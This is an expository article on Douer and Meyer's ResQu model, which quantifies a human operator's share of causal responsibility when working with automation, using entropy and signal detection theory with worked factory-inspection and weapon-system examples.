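# When a Human Operator Shares Causal Responsibility with Automation: Independent Information and Better Choice of Action

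## What it means to share responsibility with a machine

Causal responsibility is the actual contribution of a person's actions to an outcome. This contribution can be hard to state when people work with automation, because the machine contributes too. For example, a bank's fraud detector or an intensive care monitor collects and processes evidence before anyone looks at it. The human operator then approves, rejects or changes what the automation proposes.

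Suppose an operator gets all information about an event through the automation, takes the action it indicates is necessary, and injures someone. One could say that the operator caused all of the harm, since no one would have been injured if the operator had not acted, or almost none of it, since the operator added nothing to what the automation had already determined.

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, begin from this question in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018; final version 2020). Their model uses information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty, to measure the human's share of responsibility for an outcome on a scale from 0 to 1.

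### Kinds of responsibility

The two answers sound contradictory partly because the word "responsibility" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated these with a story about a drunken sea captain. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking led to it, and the courts then held him responsible. The captain said the winter storms were responsible. A storm can be responsible in the sense of causing a loss, although it cannot be blamed or sued. *Hart on Responsibility* lists Hart's four senses as role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. Capacity responsibility is the mental capacity to understand and control what one does.

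An operator's role responsibility consists of the duties that come with the post, for which the operator must answer to others. An inspector who signs off every part leaving a factory has role responsibility for every part. Causal responsibility concerns how much the inspector's actions contributed to what left the factory. Automation, like a storm, can contribute to an outcome without having any duties. Legal responsibility, or liability, concerns what a court may impose. Moral responsibility concerns deserved blame or praise, and philosophers often make it depend on whether the person controlled the act and could have known its consequences. An inspector who passes a cracked part because of a fault in the testing equipment that nobody could have noticed has contributed to the result, but may not deserve blame for it.

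Douer and Meyer focus on the gap between role responsibility and causal responsibility. This gap can arise when an organisation gives the operator a duty without the authority to carry it out, which researchers call a responsibility-authority double bind. It can also arise when the operator has the authority, but the automation is too opaque for anyone to use that authority well. In the least obvious case, the operator may override anything, but the overrides make little difference to how often outcomes are good or bad. A court could still hold the operator fully liable in any of these cases.

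The appropriate measure of responsibility also depends on when one asks. A designer deciding where to place people in a new system wants to know what they will contribute on average across all the situations the system will meet, which is what the ResQu model measures. An investigator after an accident wants to know about one decision, and an operator whose average share is tiny may still have made the decisive mistake in that case. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, had to devise separate measures for this purpose, because a single event supplies only one value of each variable, which is not enough to estimate a probability distribution.

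Douer and Meyer took the term "comparative responsibility" from tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, where it names a doctrine for dividing responsibility among several parties. The term leaves some doubt about what exactly is divided. Paul Edelman, a professor of mathematics and law at Vanderbilt University, points out that the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of American law, lists "responsibility", "fault" and "causation" among the common words for what juries apportion. Douer and Meyer also vary in how they describe the doctrine, saying that it divides fault in their earlier paper and causal responsibility in their 2023 paper. The ResQu model measures only causal responsibility, which can differ a great deal from fault, as the example of the inspector with the faulty equipment shows.

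### Four stages at which either party can contribute

Identifying the operator's contribution requires dividing the joint task into parts. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function in a system to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Douer and Meyer built their model on this scheme.

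A factory makes metal castings, some of which have hidden cracks. A camera photographs each casting, and an inspector may also look at it or pick it up. A program uses the photograph to estimate the probability that the casting is cracked. The inspector makes their own estimate and may take the program's into account. Then a person or a machine decides whether to reject the casting or pass it. Finally, a robot arm or the inspector puts it in the corresponding bin.

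Independent information enters at the first stage. An inspector who sees only the camera's photograph knows nothing about the casting that isn't already in the automation's data. But if the inspector taps the casting with a hammer and hears a dull note, that sound is evidence no one could recover from the photograph, and it can change the estimate at the second stage.

The operator can contribute a better choice of action at the third stage. Two parties may agree that a casting has a 10% chance of being cracked and still disagree about what to do with it, because the choice depends on how bad it is to ship a cracked casting and how bad it is to scrap a sound one. In the ResQu model, the automation's algorithm determines its selection from the data, using any values the designers assigned to the outcomes. The operator's selection depends on the operator's own valuation of the outcomes. An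 inspector who judges more accurately than the designers did how bad a missed crack is will choose better from the same evidence.

The fourth stage is the most visible and can be the least informative. In Douer and Meyer's worked example, a weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets and engages an object if and only if the operator selects that action. The operator's share of responsibility can still be close to zero, because the operator may follow the automation's classification almost every time.

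### Signal detection

Comparing an operator with a machine requires separate measures of how well each can tell cracked castings from sound ones and how readily each rejects a casting. Signal detection theory, which psychologists and engineers use to study decisions on uncertain evidence, provides both measures.

Suppose the inspector judges each casting by the dullness of its note. Cracked castings ring duller on average, but some intact ones ring duller than some cracked ones, so any cutoff the inspector chooses will produce errors. Rejecting a cracked casting is a hit, and rejecting an intact one is a false alarm. The other two outcomes don't need separate rates, because the rate of missed cracks is one minus the hit rate, and the rate of correctly passed intact castings is one minus the false alarm rate.

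Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports an experiment in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons enterprise examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They correctly rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the acceptable ones. The 85% alone would be a poor measure of their skill, because an inspector who rejected every part would score 100%.

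Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. In the simplest version of the theory both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide, and then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For See's pooled figures this gives 1.04 − (−0.39), or about 1.4. A d′ of 0 would mean that the inspectors could not tell the two kinds of part apart at all.

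The response criterion, β, is the strength of evidence a detector needs before it responds "signal", which here means "defective". It is the likelihood ratio at the cutoff, or how many times more probable the observation would be if the item were defective than if it were sound. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, shows why β must be kept separate from sensitivity. In his example, two people try to recognise faces they have seen before. One has a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%; the other has 98% and 50%. Both have a sensitivity (d′) of 2.0, but the second says "old" on weaker evidence, with a β of about 0.14 compared with 1 for the first. The first person seems to have the better memory only because of this difference in β, which makes the first right 84% of the time, averaged over old and new faces, and the second 74%.

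Where should the cutoff be? For someone who wants the highest expected payoff the best criterion is

β* = (1 − p)/p × a/b.

Here p is the proportion of defective items, a is how much better it is to pass a sound item than to reject it, and b is how much better it is to reject a defective item than to pass it. If one casting in five is cracked, a is 2 and b is 3, then the best criterion β* is 4 × 2/3, or about 2.7. An inspector with a d′ of 2 should catch 69% of the cracked castings and reject 7% of the sound ones. If the castings are for brakes and b rises to 40, β* falls to 0.2. With the same evidence, the same inspector should now catch 96% of the cracked castings and reject 42% of the sound ones, because passing a cracked one is worse.

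The automation is also a detector, with its own sensitivity and criterion. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, therefore treat aided decisions as the joint performance of two detectors, whose information must not be perfectly correlated, since otherwise one would be redundant. A sensible inspector with a reliable alarm uses two cutoffs, accepting weaker evidence of a crack when the alarm sounds and requiring stronger evidence when it is silent. The decision thus depends on both the alarm and the inspector's own evidence, in proportions that vary with the quality of each.

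### Entropy and conditional entropy

Entropy offers a way to measure those proportions. It is a measure of uncertainty that goes back to Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). For a variable X whose possible values have probabilities p, it is

H(X) = −Σ p log₂ p,

in units of bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

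Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. For example, suppose a fair coin is under a cup and a sensor reads it correctly nine times in ten, whichever side is up. Before the reading, the uncertainty is 1 bit. After a reading of "heads", the chance of heads is 90%, which leaves 0.47 bits. A reading of "tails" leaves the same amount, so the conditional entropy is 0.47 bits. It would be 0 with a perfect sensor and 1 bit with a sensor pointed at some other coin.

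The same calculation works with the inspector's decision in place of the coin and the alarm in place of the sensor. If the inspector rejects a casting only when the alarm sounds, and always does so then, anyone who knows whether it sounded can predict the decision, and the conditional entropy is 0. If the decisions are statistically independent of the alarm, all the uncertainty remains. In the ResQu model, the human share of responsibility is the remaining uncertainty divided by the initial uncertainty. But entropy measures only unpredictability. An inspector who ignored the castings and tossed a coin would also leave a full bit of uncertainty after every alarm, so a large share doesn't prove that the human contributed anything useful.

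### The claim

Douer and Meyer conclude, mainly, from their discussion of how to design such systems, that "humans only have significant comparative responsibility when they make unique contributions", meaning contributions that supplement or exceed what the automation can do at certain functions. Their two examples are an operator who has independent sources of information and one who is "better able to select actions".

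Douer and Meyer claim that an operator must make a unique contribution to have a significant share of causal responsibility, but not that every such contribution is enough. They give independent information and better choice of action as examples, so there could be other ways to contribute. They set no threshold at which a share becomes significant. If an operator knew only what the automation reported and followed its advice, the claim implies that the operator caused little or none of the harm. It does not settle whether the operator neglected a duty or ought to pay damages.

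Douer and Meyer derived the claim from a model, not from observing operators. The general model assumes that the probabilities for the person and the machine are stable over time, and it ignores how long decisions take. The weapon example adds stronger assumptions. Its operator always maximises expected payoff, knows the automation's sensitivity and cutoff, and observes properties that, for a given type of object, are uncorrelated with those the automation measures. Douer and Meyer describe this as a best-case scenario. An operator who underrates a good alarm, or overrates their own hearing, will override the alarm too often. They will then make worse decisions and have a larger share of responsibility for the outcome than the model calculates.

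## How the human share is computed

The ResQu model starts from the action that the person and the machine end up taking together, which Douer and Meyer call Z. In the factory, Z is whether a casting goes into the scrap bin or gets shipped. The automation's part consists of its measurements Y₁, …, Yₘ, its analysis Yₐ (the probabilities it assigns to the possible situations) and the action it selects, Yₛ. The human share is

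Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁, …, Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z).

The denominator of the human share is how uncertain someone would be about a casting's fate if they knew only how often the factory scraps castings. The numerator is how uncertain they would still be after seeing everything the automation measured, calculated and selected. If the uncertainty starts at 0.8 bits and falls to 0.2 bits, the human share is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Douer and Meyer attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human because nothing else in their model could produce it.

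### Where the formula comes from

Douer and Meyer combined the four-stage scheme of Parasuraman and colleagues with a method devised by the systems theorist Roger Conant. In *Laws of Information Which Govern Systems* (1991, first published in 1976), Conant treats every variable in a system as a source of messages about its own value. Variables that affect one another are not statistically independent, and information theory can measure how far they are from independence. Conant calls this departure "constraint" rather than "dependence", because "dependence" would suggest that one particular variable depends on the other.

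A measure of causal responsibility has to reflect who influenced whom, which entropies alone don't show. Douer and Meyer supply the direction with a diagram of which variables feed into which. Their general diagram lets information pass both ways between person and machine, and the formula can then understate the person's influence. Suppose an inspector taps a casting and types "dull note" into a program, which then selects an action. Anyone who knows the program's analysis and selected action can predict the outcome with certainty, so the inspector's share is 0, even if what the inspector typed determined the action.

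The ratio itself is related to the uncertainty coefficient of the econometrician Henri Theil,

U(X|Y) = [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / H(X),

which is the fraction of the uncertainty about X that disappears once one knows Y. It works for categories with no natural order, and it detects associations that aren't linear. The human share is the fraction that stays. Douer and Meyer stress that their measure covers a whole system of interdependent variables, whereas Theil's covers the association between two. When the automation contributes only a single variable, however, the human share is simply 1 − U.

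### The short form

Suppose the program only makes a recommendation, Y, and the inspector has the final say. The inspector chooses an action, X, and the robot arm carries it out. Since Z always matches X, one can replace Z with X in the formula. Douer and Meyer also let the recommendation Y stand for everything the automation did, which gives

Resp(Z) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X).

H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, or the combined uncertainty about the recommendation and the action. Subtracting the uncertainty about the recommendation leaves the uncertainty about the action once the recommendation is known. The short form doesn't apply if the automation can overrule the operator, as automatic emergency brakes in a car can, because Z and X may then differ.

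Here is how an inspector might respond to recommendations on 100 castings:

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommends rejecting | 18 | 2 |
| Program recommends passing | 12 | 68 |

The inspector rejects 30 of the 100 castings, so H(X) is 0.88 bits. After a recommendation to reject, the inspector rejects 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. After a recommendation to pass, the inspector rejects 15% of the time, which leaves 0.61 bits. The program recommends rejecting 20 castings and passing 80, so the average uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.61, or 0.58 bits. The human share is 0.58/0.88, or 0.66.

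The human share can be this high even though the inspector agrees with the program on 86 castings out of 100, because much of that agreement comes from both of them passing most castings. Someone who had never seen a recommendation could guess "pass" every time and be right about 70 of the 100.

The 2019 paper on Douer and Meyer's first experiments misprints the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), which is the uncertainty about the recommendation for someone who knows the action, rather than the reverse. In the example, this would give a share of 0.48. It can also give a share above 1. If the program recommended rejecting half the castings and the inspector rejected one in ten at random, the result would be about 2.1. The misprint recurs in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2022), which reports an experiment with two alert systems.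 It makes no visible difference to the predictions there because each alert sounds about as often as an optimal operator would reject an item. Both versions of the formula therefore give the reported shares of 12% with the more accurate alert and 69% with the less accurate one.

A more serious difficulty is that the short form can give a larger share than the general formula, because a bare recommendation contains less information than the data behind it. Suppose the program was confident about 10 of the 20 castings it recommended rejecting, and the inspector rejected all 10 of those and 8 of the other 10. It was also confident about 60 of the 80 it recommended passing, and the inspector rejected 3 of those and 9 of the other 20. This pattern can arise even if the inspector never saw the program's confidence, because castings that look badly cracked in a photograph also tend to sound dull.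 The program's confidence helps to predict the inspector's actions, so taking it into account along with the recommendation lowers the share from 0.66 to 0.50. The two formulas agree only when the recommendation contains everything in the automation's data that helps to predict the action.

An analyst can fill in the table by counting real decisions, which gives the measured share, or by calculating what an ideal operator would do, which gives the optimal share. The calculation uses the hit and false-alarm rates of both parties. Suppose one casting in five is cracked, and the program recommends rejecting 69% of the cracked castings and 7% of the sound ones. Suppose also that, after such a recommendation, the inspector rejects 97% of the cracked castings and 80% of the sound ones. The probability that both reject a casting is then

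0.2 × 0.69 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.07 × 0.80 = 0.18.

The other three cells work the same way. The rates depend on the sensitivities and response criteria of the human and the automation, so the human share does too.

### Shares of 0 and 1

The share is 0 if the recommendation completely determines the action:

| | Inspector rejects | Inspector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommends rejecting | 20 | 0 |
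| Program recommends passing | 0 | 80 |

*Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) applies the model to a control room where the alerts were so likely to be right, compared with the operator's own judgement, that an operator who wanted to minimise costs should always have followed them. The paper concludes that such an operator has no causal responsibility for the outcomes, and that the same is true of operators who must follow a strict procedure based only on the automatic indications. With a strict procedure, the operator's share would be 0 even if the alerts were usually wrong and the operator knew it.

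The formula gives a share of 0 whenever the recommendation is enough to predict the human's action. Douer and Meyer describe a share of 0 as full compliance with the automation, but an inspector who always did the opposite of what the program recommended would also have a share of 0, despite reversing the outcome for every casting.

The share is 1 if the action is statistically independent of the recommendation:

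| | Inspector rejects | Inspector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Program recommends rejecting | 4 | 16 |
| Program recommends passing | 16 | 64 |

This inspector rejects one casting in five whatever the program recommends, so the two agree on 68 castings out of 100 only by chance. An inspector who rejected castings at random could produce the same table.

If the inspector passes every casting, the share is undefined, because there is no uncertainty about the action before or after the recommendation is known, and the ratio is 0/0. Douer and Meyer define the share as a number from 0 to 1 without discussing this case. Choosing a value by convention would be arbitrary, because an action that never varies meets the conditions for both extremes. It is independent of the recommendation, as when the share is 1, and anyone who knows the recommendation can predict it, as when the share is 0. Looking at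 operators who almost always act the same way does not settle the value either. An operator who rejects one casting in a thousand has a share of 0 if the rejections occur exactly when a rare alarm sounds, but a share of 1 if the operator ignores the alarm.

The undefined case can be important. An officer who refuses every strike a targeting system proposes has a decisive effect on what happens, but the model can't assign that officer a share.

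### Approving an action and being able to stop it

Debates about autonomous weapons often distinguish a human "in the loop", who must approve an attack before it proceeds, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. In Douer and Meyer's weapon example, both kinds of operator can also order an attack on an object that the automation classified as a non-target, and the model gives both the same share of causal responsibility.

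X stands for what the operator chooses, whether or not the choice requires movement. An operator in the loop who wants to attack presses a button, while one on the loop does nothing. If both have the same information and preferences, and enough time to carry out their choices, they produce the same table of recommendations and actions. Douer and Meyer conclude that the difference between the two arrangements "is not always as substantial as commonly perceived", but note that their comparison neglects time.

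Time can matter a great deal, however. Suppose the conveyor now moves so fast that the inspector with a share of 0.66 responds too late half the time, at random. If the robot needs approval before it rejects a casting, it will reject only 9 of the 20 castings that the program recommends rejecting, although the inspector wanted to reject 18. If the robot rejects them unless the inspector intervenes, it will reject 19. In both arrangements the inspector must act to reject a casting that the program would pass, so those rejections fall from 12 to 6. Calculated from what happened to the castings, the human share is now 0.83 when the robot needs approval and 0.45 when it doesn't. The higher figure counts the 9 missed approvals as a human contribution, so it doesn't mean that the inspector has more control.

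People may also leave the default in place when they have time to change it. Saad and Meyer (2025), in *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this with 400 participants, who detected signals with the help of automation. Participants tended to contribute less when they only supervised the automation's decisions than when it advised them. Their behaviour generally matched the predictions of an existing model of the human contribution, which Saad and Meyer had adapted to account for how a system presents the automation's role. A designer who replaces the operator's approval with a power to stop the automation should therefore expect the operator to contribute less, even if the original model gives both arrangements the same share.

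### What the model assumes

Besides stable probabilities, Douer and Meyer assume that the joint system is ergodic, which means that its probabilities can be estimated from a long enough record. People's behavior isn't stable while they are learning to use a new system. Suppose an inspector ignores the program for a week, as in the table for a share of 1, then comes to trust it and follows it every time the next week. The share is 1 in the first week and 0 in the second, but pooling the two weeks gives 0.79, which is neither week's share nor their average. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the share repeatedly and checking whether it stabilizes.

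The analyst must also know the probabilities, either from the properties of the system or from long observation. If the estimates are rough, Douer and Meyer recommend varying them to see how much the share changes. In the weapon example, they found that they could narrow the share to a limited range with only an approximate value for the ratio between the human's sensitivity and the automation's.

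Finally, the model assumes no noise inside the system, meaning that nothing goes wrong at random between the decision and the result. Sensors may be inaccurate, because the analyst knows their readings. But suppose an inspector follows every recommendation, and the robot arm puts one casting in twenty in the wrong bin. The general formula would give a human share of 0.37, all of it due to the arm's errors. An analyst can avoid this by calculating the share from the inspector's recorded choices, but the share then describes those choices rather than what happened to the castings.

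### Decisions that change over time

Some decisions are made in stages, and the evidence, the automation's accuracy or the operator's alertness may change between them. In *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, Saad and Meyer (2024) developed a model for such cases that doesn't require stable probabilities. It is based on causation strength, the idea that one factor can have a stronger or weaker effect on whether something happens. The model measures how much the automation influences the operator's decision, and Saad and Meyer derive the human's causal responsibility from that.

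Saad and Meyer applied the model to an operator who must put something into one of two categories while conditions change. They found that the automation has a major influence only with certain combinations of its sensitivity (its ability to tell the categories apart) and the operator's. The automation needs high sensitivity to have much influence, but an operator who is also good at telling the categories apart is unlikely to abandon their original position, however good the automation is.

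An operator's sensitivity can fall during a shift, for instance through fatigue. The automation may then start to influence decisions that the operator would earlier have made on their own evidence, which reduces the operator's causal responsibility. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". A share calculated for rested inspectors may be wrong for the same inspectors at the end of a night shift, even if the program and the castings haven't changed.

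The automation's influence may also depend on when its advice arrives. In the experiment reported in *Aided Decision Processes in Dynamic Events* (2025), participants made a series of linked decisions using a decision support system. They largely followed the rules for good decisions, but they weighted the system's advice by how accurate they thought it was, which sometimes differed from its actual accuracy. Most made up their minds in the first stage, so later advice was less likely to change the outcome. Participants also typically took longer to decide when they used the system, which is a drawback for an operator who has only a few seconds to stop an action.

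## When the operator has information the automation lacks

How much the sound of a hammer tap raises the inspector's share of causal responsibility depends on how well the sound reveals cracks compared with the program's photograph, and on whether the two tend to be misleading for the same castings.

### One cutoff after a flag, another without

Suppose a proportion p of the castings are cracked, and the program flags a proportion h of the cracked ones and f of the sound ones. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the probability that a flagged casting is cracked:

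P(crack | flag) = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f].

For an unflagged casting, 1 − h and 1 − f replace h and f. A rational inspector substitutes the revised probability for p in the formula for the best response criterion, β* = (1 − p)/p × a/b. A flag makes a crack more probable and so lowers the criterion, while the absence of a flag raises it.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, point out that the size of this adjustment, measured as the ratio of the two criteria, depends only on how good the aid is, not on the inspector's hearing or the payoffs. Hearing does affect how far apart the two cutoffs are on the scale of dullness. If zero on that scale is halfway between the averages for sound and cracked castings, each cutoff is at ln β / d′, where d′ is the inspector's sensitivity. For an inspector with poor hearing, a small difference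 in dullness is weak evidence, so only an extreme note can outweigh the program's report.

### A worked case

In their first experiments, Douer and Meyer simulated an inspection task in which 400 of every 1,000 items were defective. Operators earned 1 point for a correct decision, lost 1 for rejecting a sound item and lost 2 for passing a defective one. The operator had a sensitivity of 1 and the automation 2.3. The automation used a criterion of 1, which is also the best criterion for an operator working alone, since (0.6/0.4) × (2/3) = 1.

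If the items are 1,000 castings, 400 of them cracked, the program flags 350 of the cracked ones (87.5%) and 75 of the sound ones (12.5%), or 42.5% of the total. A flagged casting therefore has a 350/425, or about 0.82, chance of being cracked. Of the 575 unflagged castings, 50 are cracked, so the chance is about 0.09.

With these probabilities, the inspector's best criterion is 0.14 after a flag and 7.0 otherwise. Since the inspector's sensitivity is 1, the cutoffs are simply the natural logarithms of these numbers, −1.95 and +1.95. Sound castings average −0.5 on this scale and cracked ones +0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The inspector should thus pass a flagged casting only if it rings clearer than about 93% of sound castings do, and reject an unflagged one only if it rings duller than about 93% of cracked castings do. Notes like these are rare:

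| Per 1,000 castings | Inspector rejects | Inspector passes |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags | 417 | 8 |
| Program does not flag | 8 | 567 |

For this table H(X) is about 0.983 bits and H(X|Y) about 0.116 bits, so the human share is 0.116/0.983, or 12%.

The inspector's hearing is useful on its own but adds little when the program is available. An inspector working without the program would score about 260 points per 1,000 castings, whereas rejecting everything or passing everything would lose 200. Always following the program would score 700, and the inspector's roughly 16 overrides, about three in five of which are right, raise this only to 707.

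Even this small gain requires some evidence about where the program is likely to be wrong. According to the probability analysis in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013), a user without such evidence would do better to routinely accept or routinely ignore the aid's advice than to consider it case by case. An inspector without a hammer should follow this program every time and would have a share of 0.

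The inspector adds so little partly because a flag contains less information than the program's analysis. If the program displayed its score for each casting, and the two sources were uncorrelated, the pair could reach a joint sensitivity of √(1² + 2.3²), or 2.5. Joint sensitivity is the d′ that a single detector would need to perform as well as the pair. With only a flag, the pair reaches 2.33, barely more than the program alone.

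Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern when they searched for the best setting of a binary aid. A person with a sensitivity of 1 who works with an aid of sensitivity 2 can raise the joint sensitivity only to about 2.06. Two detectors with a sensitivity of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, a much larger improvement over either alone. Meyer and Kuchar also calculated that when one party is far more sensitive than the other, even a modest error in how much weight the person gives the aid can make the pair perform worse than the better detector alone.

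An operator's independent information can be more useful in combination with the automation's than it is alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a very rare disease that a doctor should treat only if the diagnosis is certain enough. Neither the doctor's bedside observations nor an AI system's analysis of records and laboratory tests may be enough alone to justify treatment. But if the two draw on different evidence and both point to the disease, together they can make the diagnosis certain enough to treat. The doctor's observations would then be useful even though they would never have changed the decision without the AI system.

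### How the share depends on the two sensitivities

For their experiments Douer and Meyer calculated the optimal share for every combination of a less accurate and a more accurate operator and automation:

| | Automation d′ = 1 | Automation d′ = 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Operator d′ = 1 | 69% | 12% |
| Operator d′ = 2.3 | 87% | 47% |

In the top row, the operator has the same independent information in both cases, but replacing the less accurate automation with the more accurate one cuts the operator's share from 69% to 12%. To have a significant share, the operator therefore needs an independent source of information that is good compared with the automation.

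Douer and Meyer state the general pattern in two propositions. According to Proposition 1, the human share of responsibility decreases with the automation's sensitivity and increases with the operator's own.

As the automation becomes more sensitive, it flags nearly all the defective items and almost none of the sound ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a defect then approaches 1 after a flag and 0 without one, so the operator's two cutoffs move apart until hardly any observation falls beyond them. The operator therefore follows the automation almost every time, and the uncertainty that remains once its output is known approaches 0.

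The proof for the operator's sensitivity uses the formula ln β / d′ for each cutoff. The two criteria (β) depend on the automation and stay fixed, so the cutoffs move closer together as the operator's d′ rises. An operator whose cutoffs are nearly the same makes nearly the same decisions with or without a flag. Douer and Meyer infer that the operator's actions depend less on the automation's classification as d′ rises.

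Proposition 2 concerns the ratio R of the automation's sensitivity, d′A, to the operator's, d′H, when both attach the same values to the outcomes. According to the proposition, the human share approaches 0 as R grows without limit, and approaches 1 as R approaches 0. The proof bounds the joint sensitivity between d′A and √(d′H² + d′A²). When R is very large, these bounds almost coincide, so the operator's evidence can hardly improve on the automation, and a rational operator will rely on the automation alone. The same reasoning with the roles reversed is meant to show that an operator far more sensitive than the automation has a share of 1.

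That second limit holds only if the automation's own sensitivity approaches 0. An inspector who always knows whether a casting is cracked has no use for the program. The program's sensitivity is negligible compared with this inspector's, so R is 0. But the program's flags still help predict what the inspector will do, because both tend to be right. Using the numbers from the worked case, the perfect inspector's share of the responsibility is 55% with a program whose d′ is 2.3, and 89% with one whose d′ is 1. The entropy ratio counts any association between flag and action as the automation's contribution, even when the flag did not influence the action.

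In their weapon example, Douer and Meyer calculated how quickly the operator's share of responsibility changes between these extremes. They varied both sensitivities from 0.6 to 3, with one object in five being a target. The operator's share fell below 20% once the automation was more than twice as sensitive as the operator, and was very close to 0 when it was more than three times as sensitive. When the automation was less than a third as sensitive as the operator, the operator had nearly all the responsibility.

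Douer and Meyer report that these conclusions hold when the frequency of targets and the payoffs change, provided the operator and the automation share the same values and expectations. But the 20% figure is best treated as approximate, because with the defect rate and payoffs of the worked case, an operator with a d′ of 0.6 still has about a 27% share of the responsibility when working with automation that has a d′ of 1.2.

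When the operator and the automation are equally sensitive, the operator's share also depends on how sensitive they both are. In the weapon example, the share was between 60% and 80% when both sensitivities were low and between 40% and 60% when both were high. Douer and Meyer explain that inaccurate automation gives the operator little reason to change a decision, so the operator relies mainly on their own evidence, even if it is poor. When both are accurate, the automation's classification is useful evidence, and the operator gives the two sources similar weight.

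Another reason, unrelated to weighting, is that two accurate judges will often agree even if neither knows what the other thinks. In the worked case, an inspector with a d′ of 2.3 who never looked at the flags of an equally sensitive program would have a share of 77%, not 100%. If both had a d′ of 1, the inspector's share would be 99%. So some of the difference between the 69% and the 47% in the table comes from agreement about the facts and would exist without any reliance on the automation.

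### When the two sources overlap

All the optimal shares above rest on the assumption that the operator's and the automation's observations are uncorrelated within each state of the world. Among sound castings, for example, those that look cracked in a photograph must be no more likely than the others to ring dull. The two signs will still tend to occur together across a whole batch, because many of the castings that look cracked are cracked. Douer and Meyer suggest that the assumption may hold when the two parties observe different physical properties, such as an object's optical and electromagnetic signatures. It would fail if a harmless flaw in the metal both left a dark line in the photograph and muffled the note.

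Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled an operator and an automated monitor that observe partially correlated noisy channels. They found that the best alarm setting for the monitor alone does not give the best performance for the pair. Designers who tune an alarm before considering who will respond to it may therefore waste some of what the operator could contribute.

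Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, derived equations for the best performance a group of detectors can achieve. Hays (1995), in *Analysis of Group Performance in Visual Signal Detection*, sets out their formula for a group of any size whose members all have the same correlation with one another. For a group of two, it reduces to

d′joint² = (d′H² + d′A² − 2ρ d′H d′A) / (1 − ρ²),

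where ρ is the correlation between the two observations within each state. If ρ is 0, this is the familiar sum of squares. For an operator with a d′ of 1 and automation with a d′ of 2.3, it gives:

| Correlation ρ | Joint sensitivity |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.90 |
| 0 | 2.51 |
| 0.2 | 2.37 |
| 0.43 | 2.30 |
| 0.7 | 2.45 |

The operator adds nothing when the correlation ρ equals d′H/d′A, which is about 0.43 here. The numerator is then d′A² − d′H² and the denominator is that quantity divided by d′A², so the joint sensitivity is exactly d′A.

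A correlation of this size arises if the inspector has no hammer and takes a second look at the program's photograph. Suppose the inspector perceives the program's reading plus random errors. For the inspector's sensitivity to be only 1, these errors must have 4.29 times the variance of the reading. The correlation is then 1/√(1 + 4.29), or 1/2.3, which is d′H/d′A. The inspector can tell cracked castings from sound ones to some extent, and would be useful if the program failed. As long as the program works, however, the inspector's impression adds no information about the casting to the program's clearer reading.

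If the program's cutoff is the best one for the payoffs, every casting it flags is worth rejecting on the evidence in the photograph, including the borderline cases. The inspector could see from the photograph that a casting is borderline, which the program's flag doesn't show, but a noisier view of the same evidence can't justify an exception. The inspector's optimal share is therefore 0, compared with 12% for an inspector who has the same sensitivity but listens to the castings. The inspector would have a reason to override the program only if they valued the outcomes differently.

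Above a correlation of 0.43, the joint sensitivity rises again because, when two observations share most of their errors, the less accurate one can reveal those errors. If a batch of damp castings all look darker and ring duller than usual, a very dull note may be mainly a sign of dampness, and the inspector should discount the program's high score. Under the best rule, dullness is then evidence against a crack. To use this rule, the inspector would need to see the program's score and know the correlation well, and few people would think of it unprompted. If the operator and the automation are equally sensitive, the operator's evidence improves the joint sensitivity at any correlation below 1.

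In Hays's example of the extreme case, two engine gauges that always show the same thing give a flight crew no more information than one. To test the theory, Hays had eight students judge displays of nine gauges, alone and in groups, and found that groups did worse when the values that different members saw were correlated. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and ElRif (1997) had people monitor a system with an automated alarm while also performing a tracking task. The combined sensitivity of person and alarm fell as their information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially with more dependent information, which is "probably more characteristic of real-life situations".

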